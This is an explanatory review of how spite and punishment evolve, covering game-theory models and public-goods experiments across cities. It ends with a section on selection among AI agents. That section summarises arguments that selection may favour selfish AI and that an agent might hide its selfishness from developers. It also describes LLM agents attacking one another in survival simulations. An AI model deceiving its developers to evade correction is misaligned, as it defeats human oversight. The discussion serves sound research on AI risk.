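DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that, in a single game, spite is not stable if the time and energy spent on rational choice carry even a tiny fitness penalty. An agent that always takes the same action can copy what the rational residents do against each other and avoid the penalty. The only stable strategy is then to play the selfish Nash equilibrium automatically, which in the lake example means putting in 4.

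DiGiovanni and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that agents face many kinds of contest. A fixed agent needs a separate action for each, whereas a rational agent can apply one preference to all of them. They simulated ten agents that faced two versions of the fishing game, with different values of k and with m = 1. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent and occasionally to a random strategy. The simulation deducted 0.00001 from rational agents' payoffs for their reasoning. It also deducted a larger amount, 0.001 or 0.002 in most experiments, from every agent's payoff for each separate action or preference the agent used.

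With these charges, the population nearly always ended up rational, but a single fixed action won when the two games were very similar or one was extremely rare. When one game's k was close to zero, agents became spiteful if the other's was strongly negative and altruistic if it was strongly positive. With k = −0.75 in one game and k = 0.05 in the other, agents became spiteful even when they played the harsher game only a small part of the time, and their spite hardly grew once that game's share passed about 10%.

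The simulations show that spite can evolve under these conditions, but not that the conditions are common. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the charge per action at about the smallest value that would reliably produce rational agents, which was at least 100 times the charge for reasoning. They acknowledged that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argued that an agent develops the ability to reason once, while it has to learn a new habit, and when to use it, for every kind of contest. The charge per action is also small compared with the payoffs, at less than 1% of the 0.25 that a selfish player earns when k is near zero.

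Complexity costs also weaken the secret handshake, because a mutant that treats its own kind differently needs a more complicated strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that such mutants cannot invade the fixed selfish strategy in a single game, and conjectured that something similar holds across several games. Their model leaves the problem of hidden preferences unsolved because it assumes that agents see each other's preferences. They justify this assumption by arguing that agents who meet repeatedly can learn each other's preferences, but accept that agents often have reason to deceive.

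DiGiovanni and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that reinforcement-learning agents trained together might also acquire spite or altruism, because training often penalises complicated policies. The agents would need to be able to tell what their opponents want, and to face enough different games that one general preference is simpler than a separate habit for each.

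## The evolution of punishing cooperators, from 2007

People also pay to harm others when they punish them. Economists often study this in the public goods game, in which members of a group can pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the money and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. In many experiments, people gave up some of their own earnings to fine members who had contributed little, and contributions rose. Many researchers concluded that such punishment could explain why people cooperate with strangers.

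This explanation is incomplete. A Retaliator protects itself by hitting back, but a punisher gives up some of its own payoff for a benefit that the whole group shares. Anyone who contributes but never punishes gets the same benefit without that loss, so selection should remove the punishers, and then the contributors.

### When people can stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, proposed that punishers can gain a foothold if taking part is voluntary. In their model, five players chosen at random from a population of 100 can each join a public goods game or stay out. Loners stay out and receive a fixed income σ. Defectors join but contribute nothing. Cooperators contribute c. Punishers also contribute c, and then pay γ for each defector in the group to impose a fine of β on it. If S players join, of whom k contribute, w punish and y defect, the payoffs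 are:

- **Loner:** σ
- **Defector:** rck/S − βw
- **Cooperator:** rck/S − c
- **Punisher:** rck/S − c − γy

Here r is the number by which the pot is multiplied. If only one player joins, there is no game and that player also gets σ. In the main example, c = 1, r = 3, σ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3. Each player then earns 2 in a group of five cooperators and nothing in a group of five defectors, while a loner earns 1.

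Without punishers, the population cycles. A defector in a group with four cooperators gets 2.4 while each of them gets 1.4, so defectors spread until nobody contributes. Loners then do better than defectors and replace them. Once nearly everyone is a loner, the few players who join usually find only one partner. In a group of two, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the contributor, so contributing is the better choice whatever the partner does. Cooperators then spread and groups grow until defecting is the better choice again.

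Punishers can stop this cycle. They spread among loners as easily as cooperators do, because there are no defectors to punish. Once punishers are common, a defector that meets four of them is fined four times and ends up with −1.6, while each punisher gets 1.1. When new strategies arise very rarely, the population consists entirely of punishers 72% of the time and entirely of defectors only 5% of the time. If everyone has to join, it consists of defectors almost all the time, because a lone punisher among four defectors gets −1.6 and there are no loners to displace the defectors.

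The punishers' success is not permanent. Where nobody defects, cooperators earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance, which lets defectors back in. Fining loners as well as defectors reduced the punishers' share of the time from 72% to 40%, because punishers then found it harder to spread among loners.

### The same game in sixteen cities

Hauert and colleagues allowed only contributors to punish, and in their main model contributors could punish only defectors. Actual players were less selective. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds. In every round, each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If everyone contributed everything,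 each student would earn 32 tokens instead of 20, but a student always earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, they saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from any of them, up to ten times per person. Nobody learned who had punished them.

In Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, students punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment. Where it was common, the option to punish did little for cooperation:

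| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Nottingham** | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat cooperated slightly more than those in Boston until they could punish each other. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five.

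Revenge explains part of this. Students who had been punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next, and the effect was clear in seven cities. But revenge cannot explain the first round, when nobody had yet been punished. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, re-analysed that round and found that in five cities, students who had contributed less than another player were not significantly more likely to be punished by that player than students who had contributed as much or more.

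Herrmann and colleagues suggested other motives, including a dislike of do-gooders who make others look bad and a wish to finish ahead. Spending 1 token to take 3 from someone puts the punisher further ahead of the victim, but it does not increase the punisher's lead over the average of the three other members, because that average also falls by 1 token.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. These correlations don't establish causation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes an experiment that varied how many other players cooperated, and its results suggest that more cooperation leads to more antisocial punishment. If so, the low contributions in cities such as Athens are more likely an effect of antisocial punishment than its cause.

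### Letting every type punish

Rand and Nowak included antisocial punishment, which most earlier modellers had left out because it seemed illogical. Their players cooperate, defect or stay out as loners, and each also has a rule for whether to punish each of these three types. Three actions and eight punishment rules make 24 strategies, compared with four in the model of Hauert and colleagues.

After each round, one randomly chosen player changes strategy. With a small probability u it picks a new strategy at random, and otherwise it copies another player, with a probability proportional to e^π, where π is that player's payoff. If u is tiny, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of N is

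ρ = 1/[1 + Σₖ (g₁g₂…gₖ)/(f₁f₂…fₖ)],

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the values of e^π for newcomers and residents when there are i newcomers. If both types always earn the same, the chance is 1/N. From these chances Rand and Nowak calculated how much time the population spends in each state, and averaged the results over 100,000 random choices of r, σ, β and γ:

| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | All 24 strategies |
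|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| **Defectors** | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| **Loners** | 48% | 8% | 37% |

With all 24 strategies available, about 40% of players punished cooperators, 41% punished defectors and 37% punished loners. Cooperators were in the majority in fewer than 2% of the 100,000 cases.

Each of the three most common strategies punished the type that would otherwise have replaced it. Loners who punished cooperators made up 22% of the population, cooperators who punished defectors 21%, and defectors who punished loners 20%. Punishment can therefore halt the cycle at any of its three stages, and cooperators lose the advantage they had when only they could punish.

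In the main example, loners keep cooperators out by punishing them. Two cooperators among 98 peaceful loners earn slightly more than the loners, because they sometimes meet and get 2 each. But a lone cooperator among 99 loners who punish cooperators is fined four times whenever it is in a group, which leaves it with −3. Each loner is seldom in a group with the cooperator, so punishing it reduces a loner's average payoff only from 1 to 0.99. The next player to change strategy is about 54 times as likely to copy any given loner as to copy the cooperator.

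This resembles spite in Hamilton's sense, because the harm falls only on other types. Strategies that punished their own kind practically disappeared.

Rand and Nowak describe punishment as self-interested, but it protects the punisher's type more than the individual punisher. A loner who leaves the punishing to others earns slightly more than a loner who punishes, just as a cooperator who never fines defectors earns more than one who does. This hardly matters when new strategies are extremely rare, because the population never contains punishers, non-punishers and an invader at the same time. When players picked a random strategy 1% of the time, all three could be present, and the share of players who punished nobody rose from 8% to 32%, while cooperation stayed at 34%.

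Punishment also reduces everyone's payoff without making cooperation more common. Cooperation was most common where contributions were very productive and fines were nearly harmless. In a sample of the cases, those with more than 65% cooperators had an average fine of 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall.

### Loners in experiments

In this model, loners do most of the punishing of cooperators, but participants in the 16 cities could not opt out of the game. Rand and Nowak therefore predicted that many low contributors in compulsory games would rather not play, and that these people do much of the antisocial punishing.

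They tested this online with small sums of money. In the first experiment, 73 people could play a public goods game or take 50 cents instead, and then all had to play. Those who had opted out contributed about 20 of their 40 cents in the compulsory game, compared with 31 for the rest. In a second experiment with 196 people, those who had opted out of the first game also spent more on punishing full contributors in the second.

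Both results fit the predictions, but a person who dislikes group projects could behave this way however punishment evolved. The model also depends on people bringing habits from voluntary games into compulsory ones. When Rand and Nowak modelled the compulsory game, selection never favoured cooperation over defection, although many people in experiments do cooperate.

### Neighbours and groups

Cooperators benefit from having other cooperators nearby, so population structure can help them. Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010) examined whether punishment helps them further when defectors can punish too, in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, by Hauser, Nowak and Rand, summarises the result: when players on a grid played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, antisocial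 punishment stopped cooperators from invading a population of defectors. This happened when payoffs affected survival, so a player that harmed a neighbour could make room for its own offspring.

Hauser and colleagues also cite a 2012 model by Powers and others that divides the population into groups. In that model too, punishment promoted cooperation much less once antisocial punishers were included.

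### Should loners be able to punish?

A loner who gathers mushrooms instead of joining the hunt may be unable to punish the hunters. In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) showed that if loners can neither punish nor be punished, selection again favours cooperation, even though defectors can still punish cooperators.

This happens because only cooperators can still keep out the type that would replace them in the cycle. Defectors can no longer keep out loners, and loners can no longer keep out cooperators, so the population consists mainly of cooperators most of the time. Whether antisocial punishment defeats cooperation in the model therefore depends on whether people who stay out of a project can still punish those inside it, as a villager who refuses to help dig a well could by damaging it.

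Hauser and colleagues found that this remedy fails if players often try strategies at random. All the strategies are then present, and cooperators receive as many fines as defectors while loners receive none. Punishment therefore only makes joining less attractive. It is unclear how often people try strategies at random. Hauser and colleagues note that people generally avoid strategies that are worse whatever others do, but also that much play in cooperation experiments looks random.

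Reputation is another possible remedy. In models where players know how others have behaved, cooperation increases if staying out of the game damages a player's reputation less than defecting does. Punishment adds to the effect of reputation if loners do not have a worse reputation than defectors. Players may also punish together. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, found that coordinated punishment of defectors can evolve even when every strategy is possible, but that antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts.

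Changing the task may work better than changing who can punish. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. It reduced cooperation in the standard game, as in earlier studies. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, the option to punish raised contributions substantially, and people used it less. In such a game, a low contributor gains little by punishing a high contributor, because the low contribution limits what everyone receives.

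### Fair offers from spiteful rejections

Spite can also make some apparently generous behaviour more common. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder interested only in money would accept any positive offer, yet people often reject low ones, and proposers often offer half.

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, studied a version in which the proposer either offers half or keeps 90%. There are four strategies. Greedy players keep 90% and accept anything. Spiteful players also keep 90% but reject such an offer from others. Easy-going players offer half and accept anything, and strict players offer half and reject less. If each player proposes once and responds once, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

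| | Greedy | Spiteful | Easy-going | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **Spiteful** | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **Easy-going** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strict** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When players met at random, 71% of simulated populations became entirely greedy. The rest became mixtures of easy-going and strict players, and spite always died out. Forber and Smead then let players meet a different type with an extra probability s, and a random player otherwise. In a population of greedy players with a few spiteful ones, a spiteful player averages 0.9. A greedy player averages 1 − 0.9s, because it meets a spiteful player with probability s and then gets only 0.1. Spite therefore spreads if

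0.9 > 1 − 0.9s, or s > 1/9.

Once spiteful players are common, offering half becomes worthwhile. Two spiteful players reject each other's offers and get nothing, while an easy-going player gets 0.6 from a spiteful one. Rejecting a fair offer harms both players equally, so it gives a spiteful player no advantage. At s = 0.15, 73% of populations became stable mixtures of spiteful and easy-going players. Across all populations, the share of fair offers rose from 29% with random meetings to 61%. It fell to 44% at s = 0.3, because a stronger tendency to meet other types also leaves more spiteful players in the mixture.

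These populations make fairer offers but earn less. At s = 0.15, the mixture contains 54% spiteful players, and its average payoff is 0.76, compared with 1 in a population that is entirely greedy or entirely fair. The rejections are also hard to describe as punishment for unfairness, since the players who reject unfair offers make such offers themselves.

*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) compared how people responded to offers with how they divided money when the other person had no say. In two large experiments, the people who rejected low offers included some who shared fairly and some who were spiteful. This shows that spite motivates some rejections today, but not that it helped fairness evolve.

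For spite to spread in the model, players must meet other types often enough, which is difficult when one type is rare. If one player in 1,000 is spiteful and each greedy player plays a ninth of its games against that player, the spiteful player must play about 111 times as many games as anyone else. Small populations avoid this problem because s is 1/(N − 1), as in Schaffer's test, which gives spite an advantage when there are fewer than ten players. In larger populations, players would need some other reason to meet those unlike themselves, such as frequent dealings with other groups. Forber and Smead left open how such a tendency would evolve alongside spite.

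## Selection among AI agents, 2017 to 2026

In the punishment models, strategies spread because players copy others who earn more. AI agents can spread in much the same way, since developers copy programs that score well and users switch to products that serve them better. But nearly all of an agent's behaviour may come from training before this selection began.

### What developers copy and vary

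In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced population-based training, which combines selection with gradient training. Many neural networks learn side by side. From time to time, a network that is doing badly receives the weights and training settings of one that is doing better, and the computer changes the settings slightly at random. The copy starts with everything the better network has learned, whereas an animal's genes do not carry what the animal has learned.

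In DeepMind's experiments with a capture-the-flag video game, selection acted on training settings that included how much reward an agent got for events such as tagging an opponent. Agents still learned their skills through gradient training, but selection could make that training encourage attacks more or less, depending on which agents won.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also learned mainly through gradient steps, which changed its players' weights. The players trained in a league, which mainly determined whom each one faced. The league included frozen copies of earlier players, much like Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, and other players trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main ones.

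Language models can also evolve prompts and programs without changing their own weights. A model rewrites instructions or code, a test scores the result, and the best versions go into the next round, as in Digital Red Queen. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts from that experiment in his newsletter *Import AI 440* that millions of agents will compete in fields from cybersecurity to economics, and that they and their tools will evolve as a result. However, Core War programs fight because the scoring rewards outliving rivals, while agents that compete to write software would face whatever test their users apply.

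Those users also select. They adopt some products and drop others, and companies build the next version from whatever sold.

### Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt agents to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. In this argument, an agent's fitness is how widely its design spreads.

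Hendrycks concluded that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compared, for example, an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can and more, so it will sometimes do better, and companies under pressure will adopt it. Agents can also spread by merely appearing useful or by making people depend on them. Hendrycks doubted that kinship and reciprocity, which limit selfishness among animals, would give advanced AIs a reason to spare humans.

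Selfishness in this sense is much broader than aggression. It includes automating a job and leaving a worker unemployed, so even if Hendrycks is right, the agents that spread need not be aggressive.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments where biologists and economists would have built a model. Such a model would have to determine when rule-breaking agents spread. Suppose, as an invented example, that in each period an agent that breaks rules attracts 10% more users than a scrupulous one, but loses 60% of its users if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, its user base changes on average by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) = 1.07 relative to the scrupulous agent's, so it spreads. With a 20% chance, the factor is 0.97 and it declines. Lewontin's conditions hold in both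 cases, so they don't determine which kind of agent will spread.

### Who does the selecting?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point in their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*. Lewontin's conditions do not specify who chooses the survivors. Many dogs are gentle because breeders killed the aggressive ones or did not let them breed. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release and which to scrap, and GPT-4's successor did not arise from competition in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is a better analogy than natural selection.

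They add that AI designs do not form separate family lines. Companies borrow one another's ideas, and engineers redesign systems in large steps. This makes it harder for selfishness to build up over many generations.

Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeders in an appendix, where he wrote that developers formally choose what to copy but competition limits their choices. A company that breeds selfish traits out of its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, and users may already depend on an agent by the time its faults appear. Boudry and Friederich answer that competitive industries can become safer. Flying became safer because airlines that neglected safety lost passengers and paid damages, and because regulators set standards.

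The aviation example is less reassuring when the harm falls on somebody other than the customer. Passengers have good reason to avoid a dangerous airline because they could die in a crash. A firm may never notice that its purchasing agent cheats suppliers, or may be pleased with the savings. A breeder who selects the hens that lay best in shared cages can unintentionally breed bullies. Control over copying therefore restrains aggression only if the people in control measure the harm and count it against the agent. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones.

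An agent that understood how developers were selecting agents might hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich object that only an already selfish agent would do this, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. Deception could still explain how selfishness that arose another way, such as through faulty training, survived the developers' attempts to remove it.

Both sides agree that the danger would be greater if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry welcomed the distinction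 in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but argued that the uncontrolled scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest.

### Users who copy the successful

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection by users. They released the study in February, and the results below come from a version for a workshop in May. Each of 512 simulated users has an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also gives the assistant either a "Collective" attitude, which covers instructions such as "be altruistic", or a "Selfish" one, which covers instructions such as "be opportunistic".

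The assistants play one of three games for 20 rounds, in groups of 4 or 64:

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double and everyone shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Those who do not contribute also keep 1 unit.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a shared stock either gently or twice as fast. If everyone takes the faster rate when the stock is full, it disappears for good after one round.

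Willis and colleagues had each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, so the models did not choose each move during play. The researchers collected 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game.

After playing four games, each user looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer's payoff is higher by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user copies the peer's model and attitude with probability

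1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Selection is fairly weak. A user copies a peer with the same payoff half the time, and a peer whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52% of the time. A user's model or attitude occasionally changes at random. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. In the table, 0% welfare is the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% is the highest.

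| Game and group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Most common combination | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods, 4** | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 65% |
| **Public goods, 64** | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 4% |
| **Collective risk, 4** | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 57% |
| **Collective risk, 64** | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 23% |
| **Common pool, 4** | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 91% |
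| **Common pool, 64** | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 15% |

Selfish attitudes took over in every game with groups of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect the Collective attitude through group selection, because some small groups happen to consist entirely of Collective users and do very well. Group selection could not preserve assistants that always contributed to the public good, since a player in any group of four earns 0.5 more per round by keeping its unit, but most of the programs respond to what others do. In a group of four, the typical Collective program from Claude or GPT contributes if at least one other player did so in the last round, and Gemini's contributes only if all three others did.

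Group size also changes the incentive to defect. A player who keeps a unit instead of contributing it gains 0.5 in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64. In the common pool, one fast harvester reduces a full stock by 16% by the next round in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. Programs that track the stock or the number of contributors therefore barely register a single defector in a large group. The experiment does not separate these effects from group selection.

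In this simulation, a user who copies a peer adopts the peer's model and attitude and receives a new program, drawn at random from those already written for that combination. Selection changed how common each type of program was, but it could not improve any program or make it more selfish. None of the games allows one player to attack another, so the study covers overuse and free-riding rather than fighting. The results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced imitation, though larger groups remained riskier. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, which may also influence real users.

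In other models, only the people change. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) added AI agents with fixed strategies to an ultimatum game with 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who imitate those who earn more. AI responders that refused low offers spread fairness among the people better than AI proposers that always made generous offers. One such responder was enough when imitation depended only slightly on payoffs, but it took about 58 when people nearly always copied those who earned more. Refusing an offer harms both sides, so selection among humans might remove this behaviour, but the AI agents keep refusing because they are not subject to selection.

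### Language models in survival worlds

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation modelled on Sugarscape in which language models control the agents. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another, and had no explicit instruction to survive. When energy was plentiful, they reproduced and shared. Under extreme scarcity, only larger models attacked, with attack rates above 80% in some cases.

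The agents had offspring, but the important differences are between the language models, and births and deaths in the simulated world did not create those. The attacks show how models behave after training on human writing, which contains many stories of people fighting over scarce food, but they do not show that aggression evolved.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents on a nine-by-nine grid with food that regrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every agent's decisions. Agents used up some of their food each turn and died if they ran out. An agent could also spend a token to injure another on the same square. The rules in the paper give the attacker no food for this, so an attack could help it only by reducing competition, which would benefit every other survivor too.

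At moderate pressure, 9–14% of actions were attacks. The number of attacks fell from 76 when agents used 2 units of food per turn to 19 when they used 7, mostly because the agents died sooner and took fewer actions. The share of actions that were attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%.

Pasichnyk then ran a version in which agents could reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to mate, and eight "choosers" could accept or refuse. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. In a run with the same food use but no mating, agents had made 76 attacks in 60 turns.

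Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking potential mates, which is plausible but rests on a single run. That run also had a smaller grid and let agents send messages, so mate choice may not explain the difference. Seven of the 19 agents, including offspring, still did not survive. A better test would run the new rules many times with reproduction and many times without it, changing nothing else.

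In this simulation, offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes, with mutations. But only three were born, and the same language model made decisions for parents and offspring. There was too little time for selection to remove aggressive agents. The attacks disappeared because the model responded differently to a new situation.

### Three ways to score agents

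Developers who breed agents can influence how much the agents fight by choosing how to score them. The comparison below applies the theory of animal contests to AI agents, an inference that none of these AI studies tested. The agents play the Hawk-Dove game, in which the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10.

| | Head-to-head tournament | Absolute scoring | Team scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
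| **Rule** | The higher scorer in a match replaces the other | Copy agents that score well against outside opponents | Copy whole teams with high combined scores |
| **Is success relative?** | Yes, to the opponent | No opponent's loss helps by itself | Not between team-mates |
| **How many compete?** | Two at a time | Irrelevant, since candidates never meet | The number of teams, if teams meet |
| **Do losers have a future?** | No | Yes, they can make up lost points | Only if their team does |
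| **Are rivals copies?** | Makes no difference | Favours restraint if they are | Team-mates gain from restraint either way |
| **What unit is selected?** | The agent | The agent | The team |
| **Expected Hawk moves** | 100% | All or none, depending on the opponents | None within the team |

A head-to-head tournament gives the rival's loss as much weight as the agent's own gain (α = 1), so Hawks take over however many agents there are. An agent that retreats from a Hawk is eliminated, just like one that loses a fight, so avoiding injury has no value. Matches between copies do not favour restraint either, because the loser is replaced by an identical agent. If the developer instead adds up each agent's points over matches with all the others, the expected share of Hawk moves falls towards 40% as the number of agents grows.

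Absolute scoring removes the reward for harming a competitor, but it can still produce very aggressive agents. If the outside opponents attack less than 40% of the time, an agent that always attacks scores best. The developer will keep that agent, and its copies will fight whenever they meet. Testing agents against opponents that rarely attack may therefore be a poor way to select for low aggression. Against opponents that attack more than 40% of the time, the same procedure selects agents that always retreat.

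Testing each candidate against its own copies gives a different result. If an agent attacks with probability q, it and its copy average 2 − 5q² each, so the developer will keep agents that never attack. Gradient training in self-play settles at 40% instead, because each step improves the agent's reply to its opponent's current behaviour without counting the change in the opponent. Suppose that a share r of an agent's matches are against copies and the rest are against a large mixed population. The stable probability of attacking is then

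(V/C) · (1 − r)/(1 + r),

which is 13% when half the matches are against copies.

Team scoring counts team-mates' losses against each agent, so Hawks disappear, as they would if a breeder selected animals by the cage. This works only if the developer copies the whole team. A developer who picks the best team and then copies only its highest scorer may choose a Hawk that took the whole prize from a Dove.

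Teams can also be peaceful internally but aggressive towards other teams. If two teams meet and the higher scorer replaces the other, each gains from the other's losses, just as single agents do in a head-to-head tournament. The same would apply to units that include people. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a speculative proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Selection on such pairs would disfavour an AI that harmed its own human partner if the harm made the pair less successful, but it could still favour an AI that harmed the humans in other pairs.
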